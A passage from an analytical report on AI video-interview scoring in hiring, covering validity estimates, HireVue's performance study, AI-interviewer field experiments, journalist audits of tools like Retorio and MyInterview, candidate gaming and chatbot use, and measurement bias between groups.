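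The system also lists timed observations from the recording to support its scores. Two people checked 870 of these against 50 videos and found that the videos fully supported 81% of them, ranging from 90% of those about words to 75% of those about the voice. Removing the observations from the scoring lowered the correlation from .54 to .44. Removing the numerical summaries of the recording, which no recruiter could read, lowered it to .26, so a recruiter who checked every observation would still miss much of what produced the score.

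## Studies of whether the scores predict performance at work

A machine's agreement with human raters matters to an employer mainly if the ratings predict how well someone will do the job. Employers have long relied on human interviewers to make that prediction, so it is natural to compare how well the machine's scores and human interviews predict performance.

### How well human interviews predict performance

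In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. A widely cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between structured interviews and job performance at .51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered this estimate to .42 and halved the one for unstructured interviews, from .38 to .19. Structured interviews still ranked first on its list, above tests of mental ability, for which the estimate fell from .51 to .31.

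Nobody had observed a correlation of .51. The average in the studies behind it was .28, and two statistical corrections supplied the rest.

One correction allows for error in the performance ratings. When two supervisors rate the same worker, their ratings correlate at only about .52 to .60, and this disagreement lowers the ratings' correlation with any other measure. To estimate the correlation with error-free ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the interview studies, this raised the correlation from .28 to .37.

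The other correction is for range restriction. A company that hires only people with high interview scores can compare scores with performance only among high scorers. Their scores differ less than those of all the applicants did, so the correlation is smaller than it would be if the company had hired everyone. To undo this, researchers use U, the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people in the study:

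corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

The 1994 meta-analysis that Schmidt and Hunter relied on had the information to calculate U for only 14 of 245 studies. U averaged 1.47 in those 14, and applying that average to .37 gives .51.

Sackett and colleagues objected that those 14 studies were unlike most of the others. Researchers can usually calculate U only if they interviewed applicants and followed the ones who got the job. But in about 80% of the studies in such meta-analyses, they tested current employees, whom the company had hired in some other way. Those employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. If a company hired more than a tenth of its applicants by a method that correlated .50 or less with the new interview, the standard deviation of the scores would shrink by at most about 10%. The correction would then raise .37 to about .40 instead of .51.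 Because the meta-analysis did not separate the two kinds of study, Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction. They averaged the .37 with an estimate of .45 from newer studies, which gave .42.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the case for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected, and described settings where range restriction would be substantial. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that such settings are uncommon, and that they favour a correction whenever the necessary information exists. That information is often missing because the original researchers didn't report how the employees had been hired. The true average could therefore be somewhat higher than .42, but the old method of correction is not a good reason to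 believe it is .51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, reported that some practitioners were relieved by the lower figures because their own studies had never matched the old figures.

Validity also varies a lot around the average. The estimated standard deviation across settings is .19, which means that in about one setting in ten a structured interview would have a validity below .18, so an employer can't assume its own interviews are typical.

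Personality questionnaires predict job performance less well than structured interviews. The revised estimates of their correlation with performance are about .20 for conscientiousness and .10 or less for the other Big Five traits. Even a video score that perfectly reproduced people's questionnaire answers would therefore be less predictive than an average structured interview. Sackett and colleagues think methods that sample the work itself, or ask what someone did in a similar situation, tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits that seem relevant to the job.

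### HireVue's scores for real applicants

*Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, by Liff and colleagues, also compared HireVue's competency scores with performance at work. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The study covered 15 competencies, including composure, dependability, problem solving and teamwork. The interviews came from real applicants, mostly for entry-level jobs.

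Thirty people rated the answers used to train the models. They had up to two hours of general training and a further session of at least an hour for each competency. Their rating scales described novice, intermediate and expert behaviour. At least two people rated each answer, and each person rated almost 2,500 answers on average. To limit halo effects, they worked on one competency at a time, and each interview supplied answers for at most one competency. The reliability of their combined ratings averaged .66.

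The models used only transcripts. Each received a record of which words appeared in the answer and 768 numbers from RoBERTa. Ridge regression, which uses only the squared part of the elastic net penalty, then set the weights. (The researchers also penalised models for score differences between demographic groups.)

The machine scores correlated .66 with the human ratings on average, with a range of .55 to .74 depending on the competency. To measure reliability, Liff and colleagues compared the scores of applicants who had answered questions on the same competency twice, about six weeks apart on average. The two sets of scores correlated .72, compared with about .50 in Hickman's study. These are good results for interviews in which people can talk about anything they like.

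The evidence that the 15 scores measure 15 different qualities is much weaker. The average correlation between different competencies was .58 in another sample, of 48,252 interviews. Subtracting this from the .66 gives .08 for the second index of discrimination described earlier, compared with .16, .10 and .02 in Hickman's three samples. The first index can't be calculated because the design did not provide human ratings of several competencies for the same interview.

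An employer who looks at a candidate's profile will notice the differences between scores, such as a high score for composure and a lower one for problem solving. The reliability of such a difference depends on the reliability of the two scores and on how closely they correlate:

reliability of a difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (.72 − .58) / (1 − .58) ≈ .33

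About two thirds of the variation in these differences would be noise. The differences could be more reliable if part of the .58 comes from something that affected the whole interview that day, such as a cold. But the employer would still have much better reason to trust the overall level of a candidate's scores than the differences between them.

Communication had the most overlap, with machine scores that correlated .74 on average with the other competencies, higher than their correlation with human ratings of communication. One reason is that the raters judged communication at the same time as whichever other competency they were rating. Liff and colleagues also point out that candidates who explain themselves badly give raters less evidence of anything else. The design of the models may have added to the overlap, because the researchers trained RoBERTa to predict communication ratings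 and then used its output in all 15 models. Every score may therefore partly reflect how well the candidate explains things.

Liff and colleagues compared the scores of 1,124 people at five American organisations with measures of their performance. The correlations ranged from .20 to .27 and averaged .24, without corrections for unreliability or range restriction. At a healthcare company's call centre, 259 current agents took the interview, and a three-question customer survey measured their performance. At a manufacturer, applicants for maintenance jobs answered one question about safety. Three months after those hired had started, supervisors rated their overall effectiveness on a three-point scale.

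The comparable uncorrected figure for human structured interviews is .32, based on 105 results instead of five. The machine scores therefore seem to predict performance a little less well, but the jobs and measures of performance differ too much for a precise comparison. Nobody rated these interviews by hand, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted performance better from the same answers.

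The correlation of .24 is also for the average score across the competencies that each organisation assessed. It supports using that overall score, but it doesn't show that the "composure" score measures composure.

### What a correlation of .24 is worth

A correlation of .24 means that the scores account for about 6% of the variance in measured performance. That sounds almost useless, but an employer who hires many people can still benefit from it. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the benefit is easy to calculate:

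expected performance of those hired = correlation × their average score

The top tenth of applicants by score average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. With a correlation of .24 between score and performance, their expected performance is .24 × 1.755 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations above average. About two thirds of them would do better than the average applicant, compared with half of a group picked at random. If the employer chose the top tenth using human interviews with a correlation of .32, their expected performance would be 0.56 standard deviations above average.

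The benefit falls quickly if the employer can't be so selective. An employer that has to hire half its applicants gains only 0.19 standard deviations in average performance by choosing the top half of scorers. Even among the top tenth of scorers, about one person in three would perform worse than the average applicant.

These figures assume that the correlation of .24 also holds among applicants. It could be higher, because some organisations may have screened out low scorers before anyone measured their performance. Liff and colleagues could not correct for this because they did not know enough about how the organisations used the scores.

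### What supervisors' ratings measure

Supervisors' ratings are among the most common measures of performance, and they have some of the same problems as interviewers' ratings. A supervisor sees only part of the work, and may give higher marks to someone who is pleasant to deal with or good at explaining what went wrong. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .60, 40% of the variance in each supervisor's ratings is not shared with the other's ratings. Some of this may be error, and some may arise because the supervisors see different parts of the job.

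Correcting for unreliability accounts for disagreement between supervisors but not for a bias they share. Suppose every supervisor overrates talkative workers, and an interview model does too. If talkativeness correlates .49 with both the interview score and the supervisors' ratings, the score and the ratings will correlate .24 even if they have nothing else in common. That would match the average correlation in the HireVue study, although the score would not measure the quality of anyone's work.

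Researchers had already made a similar mistake about ratings by co-workers. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gave these a validity of .49, close to the figure for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues checked the original studies and found that many had compared co-workers' ratings with supervisors' ratings of traits such as industriousness or emotional adjustment. The .49 therefore largely reflected agreement between co-workers and supervisors in their impressions of a person, and Sackett and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

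The customer survey in the HireVue study is useful because it doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion. Customers may also prefer agents who talk well, but in a call centre that is part of the job. However, one of the three survey questions was whether the customer would recommend the company, which may depend more on its prices than on the agent. In other jobs, counts of errors, absences or completed repairs would help to show whether scores predict more than the impression a worker makes, though each covers only part of what a worker does.

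### Two field experiments with AI interviewers

Two large experiments involved AI interviews and real jobs, but neither tested whether a machine's trait scores predict performance. The table shows what people and machines did in each, with the HireVue study for comparison.

| | Who asked the questions | Who or what scored the answers | Who chose the candidates | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
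| Liff and colleagues | Pre-set questions on video | Machine | The employers | Customer surveys, supervisors' ratings and other measures of performance |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or a human recruiter | Human recruiters | Human recruiters | Job offers, starts and one-month retention |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | Language model, for skills | Human recruiters, then a hiring manager | Passing a human interview |

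For the larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the main comparison uses the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

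The AI was a voice agent that interviewed people by phone, following the same guide as the human recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter, not the AI, reviewed the interview and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to offer the person a job.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
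| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

These percentages are shares of all applications in each group. The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, though most of the company's recruiters had expected the offer rate to be the same or lower. The extra offers didn't seem to go to worse workers. Among people who started the job, about 82% in both groups were still there after a month, so the overall gain in retention came from more people starting, not from choosing people who stayed longer. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

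One explanation is that the AI collected better information. It covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for human recruiters, and it drew out more of the kinds of speech that go with job offers. Jabarian told Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the results fit "improved signal extraction". Another possibility is that recruiters judge people differently when they haven't spoken to them. In the human group, recruiters rated interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they rated conversations that they had only read or heard. They gave the AI interviews higher scores but relied on them less in deciding whom to hire, and gave more weight to the language test. An experiment in which recruiters also judged one another's interviews could separate the two explanations. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the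 recruitment company.)

A machine did score candidates in the second experiment, but it scored technical skills. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior software job to a conventional process or one that began with an AI interview. A later version excludes people who applied more than once, leaving 34,493. Two of the four authors were affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

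The AI interviewed candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and gave them a short coding task. A language model then rated each required skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Human recruiters chose 35 finalists from each of two groups. They had the AI's report for one group and only conventional application materials for the other. A hiring manager who didn't know which group the finalists came from then interviewed them and passed or failed each one.

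In the AI group, 54% of finalists (19 people) passed, compared with 34% (12 people) in the conventional group. Shuffling the group labels at random would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, although the evidence is stronger after adjusting for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics. Only a quarter of the invited applicants completed the AI interview, so the difference could also partly reflect how much the remaining candidates wanted the job.

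Aka and colleagues addressed this in another experiment, which the later version includes. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. Of the candidates they shortlisted, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by the other recruiters. This is better evidence that the reports contained useful information, though it is based on only 140 finalists.

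The outcome in both of Aka's experiments was a human interviewer's verdict, and nobody measured how the candidates performed at work. The skills were much better defined than most personality traits. A candidate either can or can't explain how to use JavaScript, and an outside developer agreed with the AI about whether a candidate had shown any knowledge of a skill in 96% of cases. These results are a good reason to use AI interviews to check technical claims on résumés, but they provide little evidence about scores for composure or conscientiousness.

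### Whether prediction is enough

An employer might accept all the doubts about what the scores measure and still want to use them. The argument would go like this:

1. An employer may reasonably prefer the candidates who are most likely to do the job well.
2. The score predicts how well people do the job.
3. It will also predict this for the candidates the employer is about to score.
4. If a score predicts performance, the employer doesn't need to know which quality it measures.
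5. The employer may therefore use the score to choose between candidates.

Few people would dispute the first premise, as long as the employer obeys the law. The fourth is well supported by research on biodata, or questionnaires about people's life and work history, which shows that people can make good predictions from an answer without knowing why it matters. Some developers score the answers by reasoning about which ones ought to matter. Others use data on past employees to set the weights, much as a machine-learning model does. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of .38 for the data-driven method and .22 for the reasoned one. The data-driven method also did better in 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways, so better questions can't explain its advantage.

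But the fourth premise would justify some uses that many employers would reject. If the Photo Big 5 predicted performance as well as pay, an employer could rank applicants by their LinkedIn photos without asking them anything. Anyone who objects must think candidates deserve more than an accurate prediction, such as a judgement based on something they have done.

The second premise is open to the objection about shared bias. If an employer trains a model on supervisors' ratings and tests it against more ratings from the same supervisors, the model will appear to predict performance even if it has only learned whom they like. Keeping supervisors happy is to some extent part of most jobs, but an employer also needs to know whether, for example, its maintenance workers repair machines properly. The HireVue results support the second premise only as far as the surveys and ratings reflect good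 work.

The third premise may fail when the setting changes, even if a score has predicted good work in the past. Suppose a model gives high scores to well-organised answers, and those scores have predicted performance because organised people tend to prepare. Once candidates can read out a well-organised answer written by a chatbot, the score may be a poor measure of how organised they are. Recruiters in Aka's main experiment already had to remove candidates whom they judged to be cheating, such as those using other browser tabs or devices during the interview. Employers who know only that a score correlates with performance have to wait for new hires to perform badly before they discover such a problem, which they could often have foreseen if they had known why the score worked.

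Employers can keep checking the correlation between scores and performance, but this takes more people than many of them hire. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .24 at the usual 5% threshold, an employer needs performance data for about 135 people. Detecting that the correlation has halved from .24 to .12 takes about 500 people. A large call centre might collect that much data within a year, but a small company might never do so and would have to rely on results from other employers. HireVue's correlations were similar across five organisations, which is encouraging, but all five were in the United States.

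The argument also leaves out what the employer or vendor tells people about the score. If prediction is the only justification, an accurate name would be something like "predicted customer rating". Calling the score "dependability" makes a further claim about the candidate, who may be rejected because of it and may come to believe it. Liff and colleagues suggest that explaining applicants' scores to them could increase their trust. But if most of the difference between two competency scores is noise, advice to work on composure rather than problem solving could easily be wrong.

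Employers also rely on the names of the scores when they decide which ones to use. In the HireVue study, each organisation's competencies were chosen after an analysis of the job, so maintenance workers answered a question about safety and call-centre agents one about composure. This makes sense only if the safety score predicts safe work better than the other scores do. A company could test this by scoring its maintenance workers on every competency and comparing the results with their accident records. If the composure score predicted accidents just as well, the safety score might still be useful, but the company would have no reason to call it a measure of safety.

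## Audits and experiments that change one thing at a time

Checking whether a safety score predicts accidents requires scores and accident records for hundreds of workers. Journalists, campaigners and most academics have neither, but they can test a product from the outside. They record a person answering a question, change something irrelevant to the trait the software scores, such as the wallpaper, and submit both versions. If the conscientiousness score changes, the wallpaper must be the reason, because the person and the answer are the same. Researchers have long tested employers in much the same way, by sending them matching applications under different names.

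For each pair of videos, the result is a difference:

d = score with the change − score without it

The difference d is easier to interpret if the auditor makes the second video by editing a copy of the first. As long as the software always gives the same file the same score, any difference is the effect of the edit. If the person records the answer again, d also reflects small changes in how she spoke and sat. Suppose scores for repeat recordings by the same person have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between two recordings has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of 10 points or more would turn up about one time in six even if the auditor had changed nothing. Averaging over 25 pairs cuts the standard deviation to 1.4, and this variation could not plausibly explain an average gap of 10 points. Scorers built on language models need a further check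 because they can give the same file different scores on different runs.

### Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

In 2021 journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested Retorio, a Munich start-up whose software produced a Big Five profile from a short video. The developers said that it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. According to *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's handbook on investigating algorithms, the journalists made several hundred clips, changing only one factor at a time. In some, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and in the same style. For others, video producers edited recordings of a larger and more diverse group of people.

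Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* lists the main results.

| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much more emotionally stable |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, less emotionally stable |
| Bookshelf or art in the background | Asian test subject | Much more conscientious and emotionally stable |
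| Altered sound | Same test videos | Little change |

Inverse gives the direction of each change but not the number of points, so it is hard to compare these shifts with the usual differences between candidates. The results for the actress could also partly reflect small differences between her performances. The edited videos don't have that problem, and a bookshelf in the background doesn't make a person more conscientious. The result for sound is odd for a product that supposedly analysed the voice. Either the model gave the voice little weight, or the journalists' changes left the features it used intact.

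Retorio didn't deny that appearance affected its scores, replying that "these factors are taken into account" just as in a normal job interview. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* that he didn't know the details of the journalists' methods, but that the software was an assisting tool and not an automatic filter.

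The comparison with a normal interview is partly fair, since human raters see the bookshelf too. In *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants*, Basch, Roulin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on a German sample of 222 people, comparing a neutral background with ones that hinted that the applicant was Muslim or gay. If such things sway the people who supply a model's labels, the model can learn to respond to them as well. But Retorio was selling an improvement on human interviewers. On an undated product page, *AI video interview*, the company promises that its software removes bias from recruitment. To test that claim, someone would have to show recruiters the same edited clips and compare how much their scores and the software's changed.

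Retorio says on the same page that only factors within the applicant's control count towards the results. Applicants can control whether a bookshelf is in view, but a headscarf may be a religious duty, and a candidate with a cheap webcam and one small window can't do much about the light. Retorio also says that it regularly tests its models for bias on large datasets such as FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race. These tests could reveal whether the models give one group lower scores on average, but not whether a bookshelf in the background raises a person's score.

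Hohenberger's point about assistance is relevant to how much harm a wrong score does. Mark Gray, a Retorio customer who spoke to MIT Technology Review, also used a screening call, a skills test and a live interview, and treated the software's profile as one piece of information among many. An inaccurate profile would do less damage there than at a company that interviewed only the top scorers, though the other steps wouldn't make the profile itself more accurate.

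The broadcaster tested the software as it was in early 2021. Vendors retrain their models, and only a new test with the same clips could show whether a bookshelf in the background still changes the scores from Retorio's later versions.

### An English test taken in German

In 2021, reporters at MIT Technology Review ran a cruder test of two companies, MyInterview and Curious Thing. They advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher through both, and chose the traits they wanted in a candidate. MyInterview scored recorded videos on the Big Five personality traits. Curious Thing interviewed people by phone and scored their English and qualities such as humility and resilience. One reporter, Hilke Schellmann, then applied.

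She first answered Curious Thing's questions normally and got 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered each question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics and got 6 out of 9, and she got 6 again when she repeated the German interview. She read the same entry to MyInterview, which returned a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, putting her in the top half of the applicants the reporters had recruited. MyInterview had transcribed her German as English words that made no sense, such as "Sociology, does it iron?"

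This test changed two things, since Schellmann both switched languages and stopped answering the questions. It is more like a chemist running an assay on pure water, because nothing in the recording could support a score for English. The right result was the lowest possible score or an error message, so the second 6 out of 9 was wrong even though it was consistent with the first.

Curious Thing's co-founder Han Xu replied that nobody had tested the system in German before, and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". His reply is partly reasonable, because few people apply for English-speaking jobs in German. But a system that can give two thirds of the available marks to someone speaking no English may also be unreliable for people who speak it badly, and employers use language scores to identify those people.

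Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said in its defence that the algorithm had inferred her personality from her voice and not from the content of her answers. If so, the 73% isn't a malfunction, since her voice was much the same in either language, but it would also mean that a candidate could say anything at all without affecting the result. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, told the reporters that intonation isn't a fair, reliable or valid basis for hiring. The studies of mock interviews partly support him, since models using only the voice matched raters' judgements much less closely than models using only words.

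### The same person in two file formats

A team at New York University took a more systematic approach in 2022 with two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from résumés and social media profiles. Neither product needed a face or a voice, but the method would work for products that do. The team started from the vendors' assumptions that personality is lasting and that the software measures it. If both are true, a person's score shouldn't depend on details that have nothing to do with the job. The researchers listed such details, submitted different versions of the same people's documents, and compared the scores. They also published their code so that others could audit other systems.

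Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text. Humantic AI repeatedly linked applicants to other data, often incorrectly, so a score could depend on information that wasn't in the document. The team found both products substantially unstable in important respects and concluded that neither could be considered a valid testing instrument.

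Instability limits validity in a way that is easy to state. Leaving chance aside, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

The ceiling is .71 with a reliability of .50, about the average for Hickman's models over two weeks, and .50 with a reliability of .25. So an unstable score can still contain some information about a trait, and the New York team's verdict depends on judging the products by the standard their vendors set. That standard seems fair here because, although people do say different things in two interviews, an employer can learn nothing about an applicant from the file format of a résumé.

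Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), a more recent audit, found the same kind of problem. It reports that two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, gave identical CVs different scores, and that Talenteria's AI video interviews had significant limitations. Talenteria (2026) responded that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them, much as Retorio had said five years earlier.

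### How much an audit can settle

A failed audit shows that something irrelevant can change a score, but not how often this happens to real candidates or how much it matters when it does. Suppose that glasses lower a score by 0.3 standard deviations, that few candidates wear them, and that an employer interviews the top tenth of scorers. Wearing glasses would then reduce a candidate's chance of an interview from 10% to about 6%, which is a serious loss for that person.

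The same effect would barely change the results of a validity study. Even if half of all candidates wore glasses, the penalty would account for only about 2% of the variance in scores, and a correlation of .24 with job performance, the average in HireVue's study, would fall to about .237. An employer could therefore have decent evidence that a score predicts performance and still be rejecting people for wearing glasses.

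A vendor might also argue that a bookshelf in the background is relevant, because people who sit in front of one may be more conscientious on average, since careful people think about what the camera will show. The Bavarian test can't rule this out, because it compared each person with himself or herself rather than comparing people who own bookshelves with people who don't. But it did show that the score can rise when the person's conscientiousness hasn't changed, which is the important fault on Borsboom's account of validity. Anyone can also put up a virtual bookshelf, and once candidates learn that it helps, it will stop distinguishing careful people from others.

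Passing an audit proves very little. A program that gave everyone 50 out of 100 would pass every test described so far except the one in German, and so would one that scored people by the number of letters in their surname. A model that receives only transcripts can't respond to glasses or wallpaper, whether or not it measures conscientiousness. To get evidence of validity, an auditor also has to change something that should affect the score and check that it does. For example, an actor could describe the same project twice, claiming to have met the deadline in one version and to have forgotten it in the other. Even if the score changed, that would show only that the software responds to stories about conscientiousness, which may be made up.

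Auditors also have to guess where the faults are. The Bavarian journalists thought to test bookshelves because people notice them. A model with thousands of features may respond to a hum in the microphone or the delay before the first word, and nobody will find out unless they think to test for it.

### What candidates do when they expect a machine

The experiments described so far changed the recording but kept the candidate's behaviour the same. Others change what candidates believe about the software without changing the software itself.

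In the large experiment on hiring customer service staff in the Philippines, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer over a human recruiter, according to Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025). But human recruiters still made the decisions, so the applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions. An AI interviewer's appearance can also affect how applicants perceive its decisions, as it did in simulated interviews with about 220 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, described in Technical University of Munich's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*.

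In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (PNAS, 2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The study combines twelve experiments and surveys with over 13,000 participants, according to University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, attributes the difference to a belief that AI values analytical qualities most. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) traces that belief to a common view of machines as purely rational, with no intuition or emotional intelligence.

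The belief that AI prefers logic may well be wrong about a particular product. In Hickman's models, phrases containing "help" raised the agreeableness score, and more smiling raised the extraversion score. A warm candidate who tries to sound logical for the AI could lose points on both without being any less warm. Another candidate who doesn't hold this belief will answer as usual, so the difference between their scores would partly reflect what they believe about AI.

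*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2025) warns that companies may end up with less varied staff if all candidates present themselves as analytical. This is plausible but depends on how employers use the scores. If every candidate's score shifted by the same amount, their ranking wouldn't change.

*Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study in *Information Systems Research* by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues. Hundreds of online job seekers recorded answers to questions such as "Why should we hire you?" Those who knew an AI would evaluate them admitted to considerably more exaggeration and "deceptive embellishments" than those who expected a human, and an analysis of the videos was consistent with their admissions. When asked whether this was ethical,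 participants said they needed to do it to perform well in an unpredictable environment.

The researchers then had both an AI system and people evaluate the videos. The AI gave candidates who exaggerated the same scores as candidates who described the same qualifications honestly. The human evaluators generally gave exaggerators lower scores and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed more authentic. This matters because people also exaggerated more in front of the AI. Melancon doesn't say how large either effect was, and a different AI system might do better.

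If less scrupulous people exaggerate more, a "dependability" score would give extra points to the less dependable candidates, which is worse than random error.

### Coaching and answers written by AI

Lakhiwal's team also told one group of candidates that the AI would analyse their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate them on teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group behaved as authentically as the people who expected a human evaluator. The result is surprising, since employers usually keep such details secret for fear that candidates will game the system. Lakhiwal acknowledges that other research has found that they do.

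The findings can be reconciled if candidates who know the criteria have less reason to invent qualifications but more reason to smile and use the right words. The Georgia study looked at honesty, so a candidate who told the truth while smiling more than usual would still count as authentic, although her score might be higher than if nobody had mentioned facial expressions.

Coaching goes further than disclosure because candidates can practise. Retorio lists both preparing private users for job interviews and pre-screening video applications among the uses of its software. A candidate who can record an answer, see a score and try again will learn what raises the score even if no one explains it. Some of this may be harmless. If coaching teaches everyone to describe a project clearly, differences in interview experience will affect the scores less, and the remaining differences in scores may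 better reflect differences between the candidates themselves. If it only teaches people how to raise their scores, Cronbach and Meehl's coaching experiment would reveal the problem.

Chatbots make coaching almost unnecessary. In a 2024 experiment, Canagasuriam and Lukacik had 245 online respondents complete a video interview. Some answered unaided, some read ChatGPT's answers word for word, and some gave ChatGPT their résumé and adapted what it wrote. Both groups that used ChatGPT got considerably higher ratings for content and overall performance. Raters judged their delivery no differently but rated them as less honest.

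Those raters were people watching videos. A model that receives only a transcript gets the improved content without whatever made the raters suspicious. Vendors that dropped facial analysis removed one source of irrelevant influence, and the bookshelf test shows why that was worth doing. But their scores now depend more on the candidates' words, the part of an interview that candidates can now most easily have written for them.

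### How a validity estimate goes out of date

A correlation between interview scores and job performance describes the people in the study and how they behaved at the time. Many of them, such as students in mock interviews and employees who already had the job, had little reason to change their behavior to get a better score from the software. If applicants behave differently when they know a machine will score them, the published correlation may not apply to them.

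Whether it does depends on how uneven the change is. If everyone's score rises by 10 points, the correlation stays the same, though an employer with a fixed pass mark will find that far more people pass. If some people's scores rise more than others', for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job, the extra differences are noise. With the old scores standardised, and s as the standard deviation of the changes,

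new correlation = old correlation / √(1 + s²)

If the changes are also unrelated to the old scores, a correlation of .24 falls to .21 when s is 0.5 and to .17 when s is 1.

AI-written answers can do more damage because they replace the information in a candidate's answer as well as adding noise. Suppose half of the applicants read out answers from a chatbot. Their scores vary as much as before but average one standard deviation higher and no longer predict how they would perform. The other half answer for themselves, and their scores still correlate .24 with performance. Suppose too that the two halves are equally good workers on average.

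| | Everyone answers unaided | Half use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and performance | .24 | .11 |
| Chatbot users among the top tenth of scorers | 0% | 87% |
| Average performance of the top tenth, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The correlation falls by about half, but the benefit of hiring the top tenth falls by more than 80%, because the inflated scores are concentrated at the top of the list. The employer would see nothing unusual in the scores. They would be higher than last year's, but a recruiter might take that as a sign of better applicants, and the vendor's validity study would still report .24.

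These numbers are invented, and real candidates who use chatbots may differ from those who don't. They might be better prepared or more comfortable with technology, which would make them better workers in some jobs. A company could test the effect by telling a random group of applicants how the software scores them and what help they may use, hiring without looking at the scores, and comparing how strongly scores correlate with job performance among those who were told and those who weren't. It would need about 1,700 hires, split evenly between the groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the correlation of this size, and it would have to repeat the experiment as candidates' habits changed.

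## Comparisons between groups of applicants, and what the law requires as proof

A validity figure such as .24 is an average over everyone in a study. A score with that validity can still put some groups of applicants at a disadvantage, so researchers also compare groups.

A difference in average scores between two groups of applicants isn't in itself evidence of a faulty assessment, because the groups may really differ. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness* that a measurement of height isn't biased just because it puts men above women on average.

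A score may also be more accurate for one group than for another. If software transcribes some accents badly, the scores of people with those accents will contain more noise, and an employer will find it harder to pick out the best applicants among them.

Measurement bias is different again. It means that people with the same level of a trait get different scores because of the group they belong to:

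average score of people in group A with trait level t ≠ average score of people in group B with trait level t

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and everyone's true conscientiousness score is either 70 or 50. The software measures group A perfectly but scores everyone in group B six points too low, perhaps because of how they speak.

| | True level 70 | True level 50 | Average true level | Average score |
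|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 people, who score 70 | 60 people, who score 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Group B | 70 people, who score 64 | 30 people, who score 44 | 64 | 58 |

Everyone in group B scores six points less than an equally conscientious person in group A, even though the two groups have the same average score and the scores rank people perfectly within each group. A vendor who compared only the averages would miss this gap. If the employer sets the pass mark at 65, 40 people from group A pass and nobody from group B does.

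Researchers can detect this bias only with a measure of the trait that doesn't share it. Studies of interview software mostly use human ratings as that measure, so they can show whether the software rates groups differently than the human raters did, but not whether the raters were fair.

### Men and women with the same ratings

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested a score for "hireability" in mock interviews for a team leader job. At least three trained assistants rated each participant on whether they would recommend hiring the person and how well the person would perform. The researchers selected 262 men and 262 women whose ratings had nearly the same average and distribution. An employer who hired the top tenth by these ratings would have hired men and women at the same rate.

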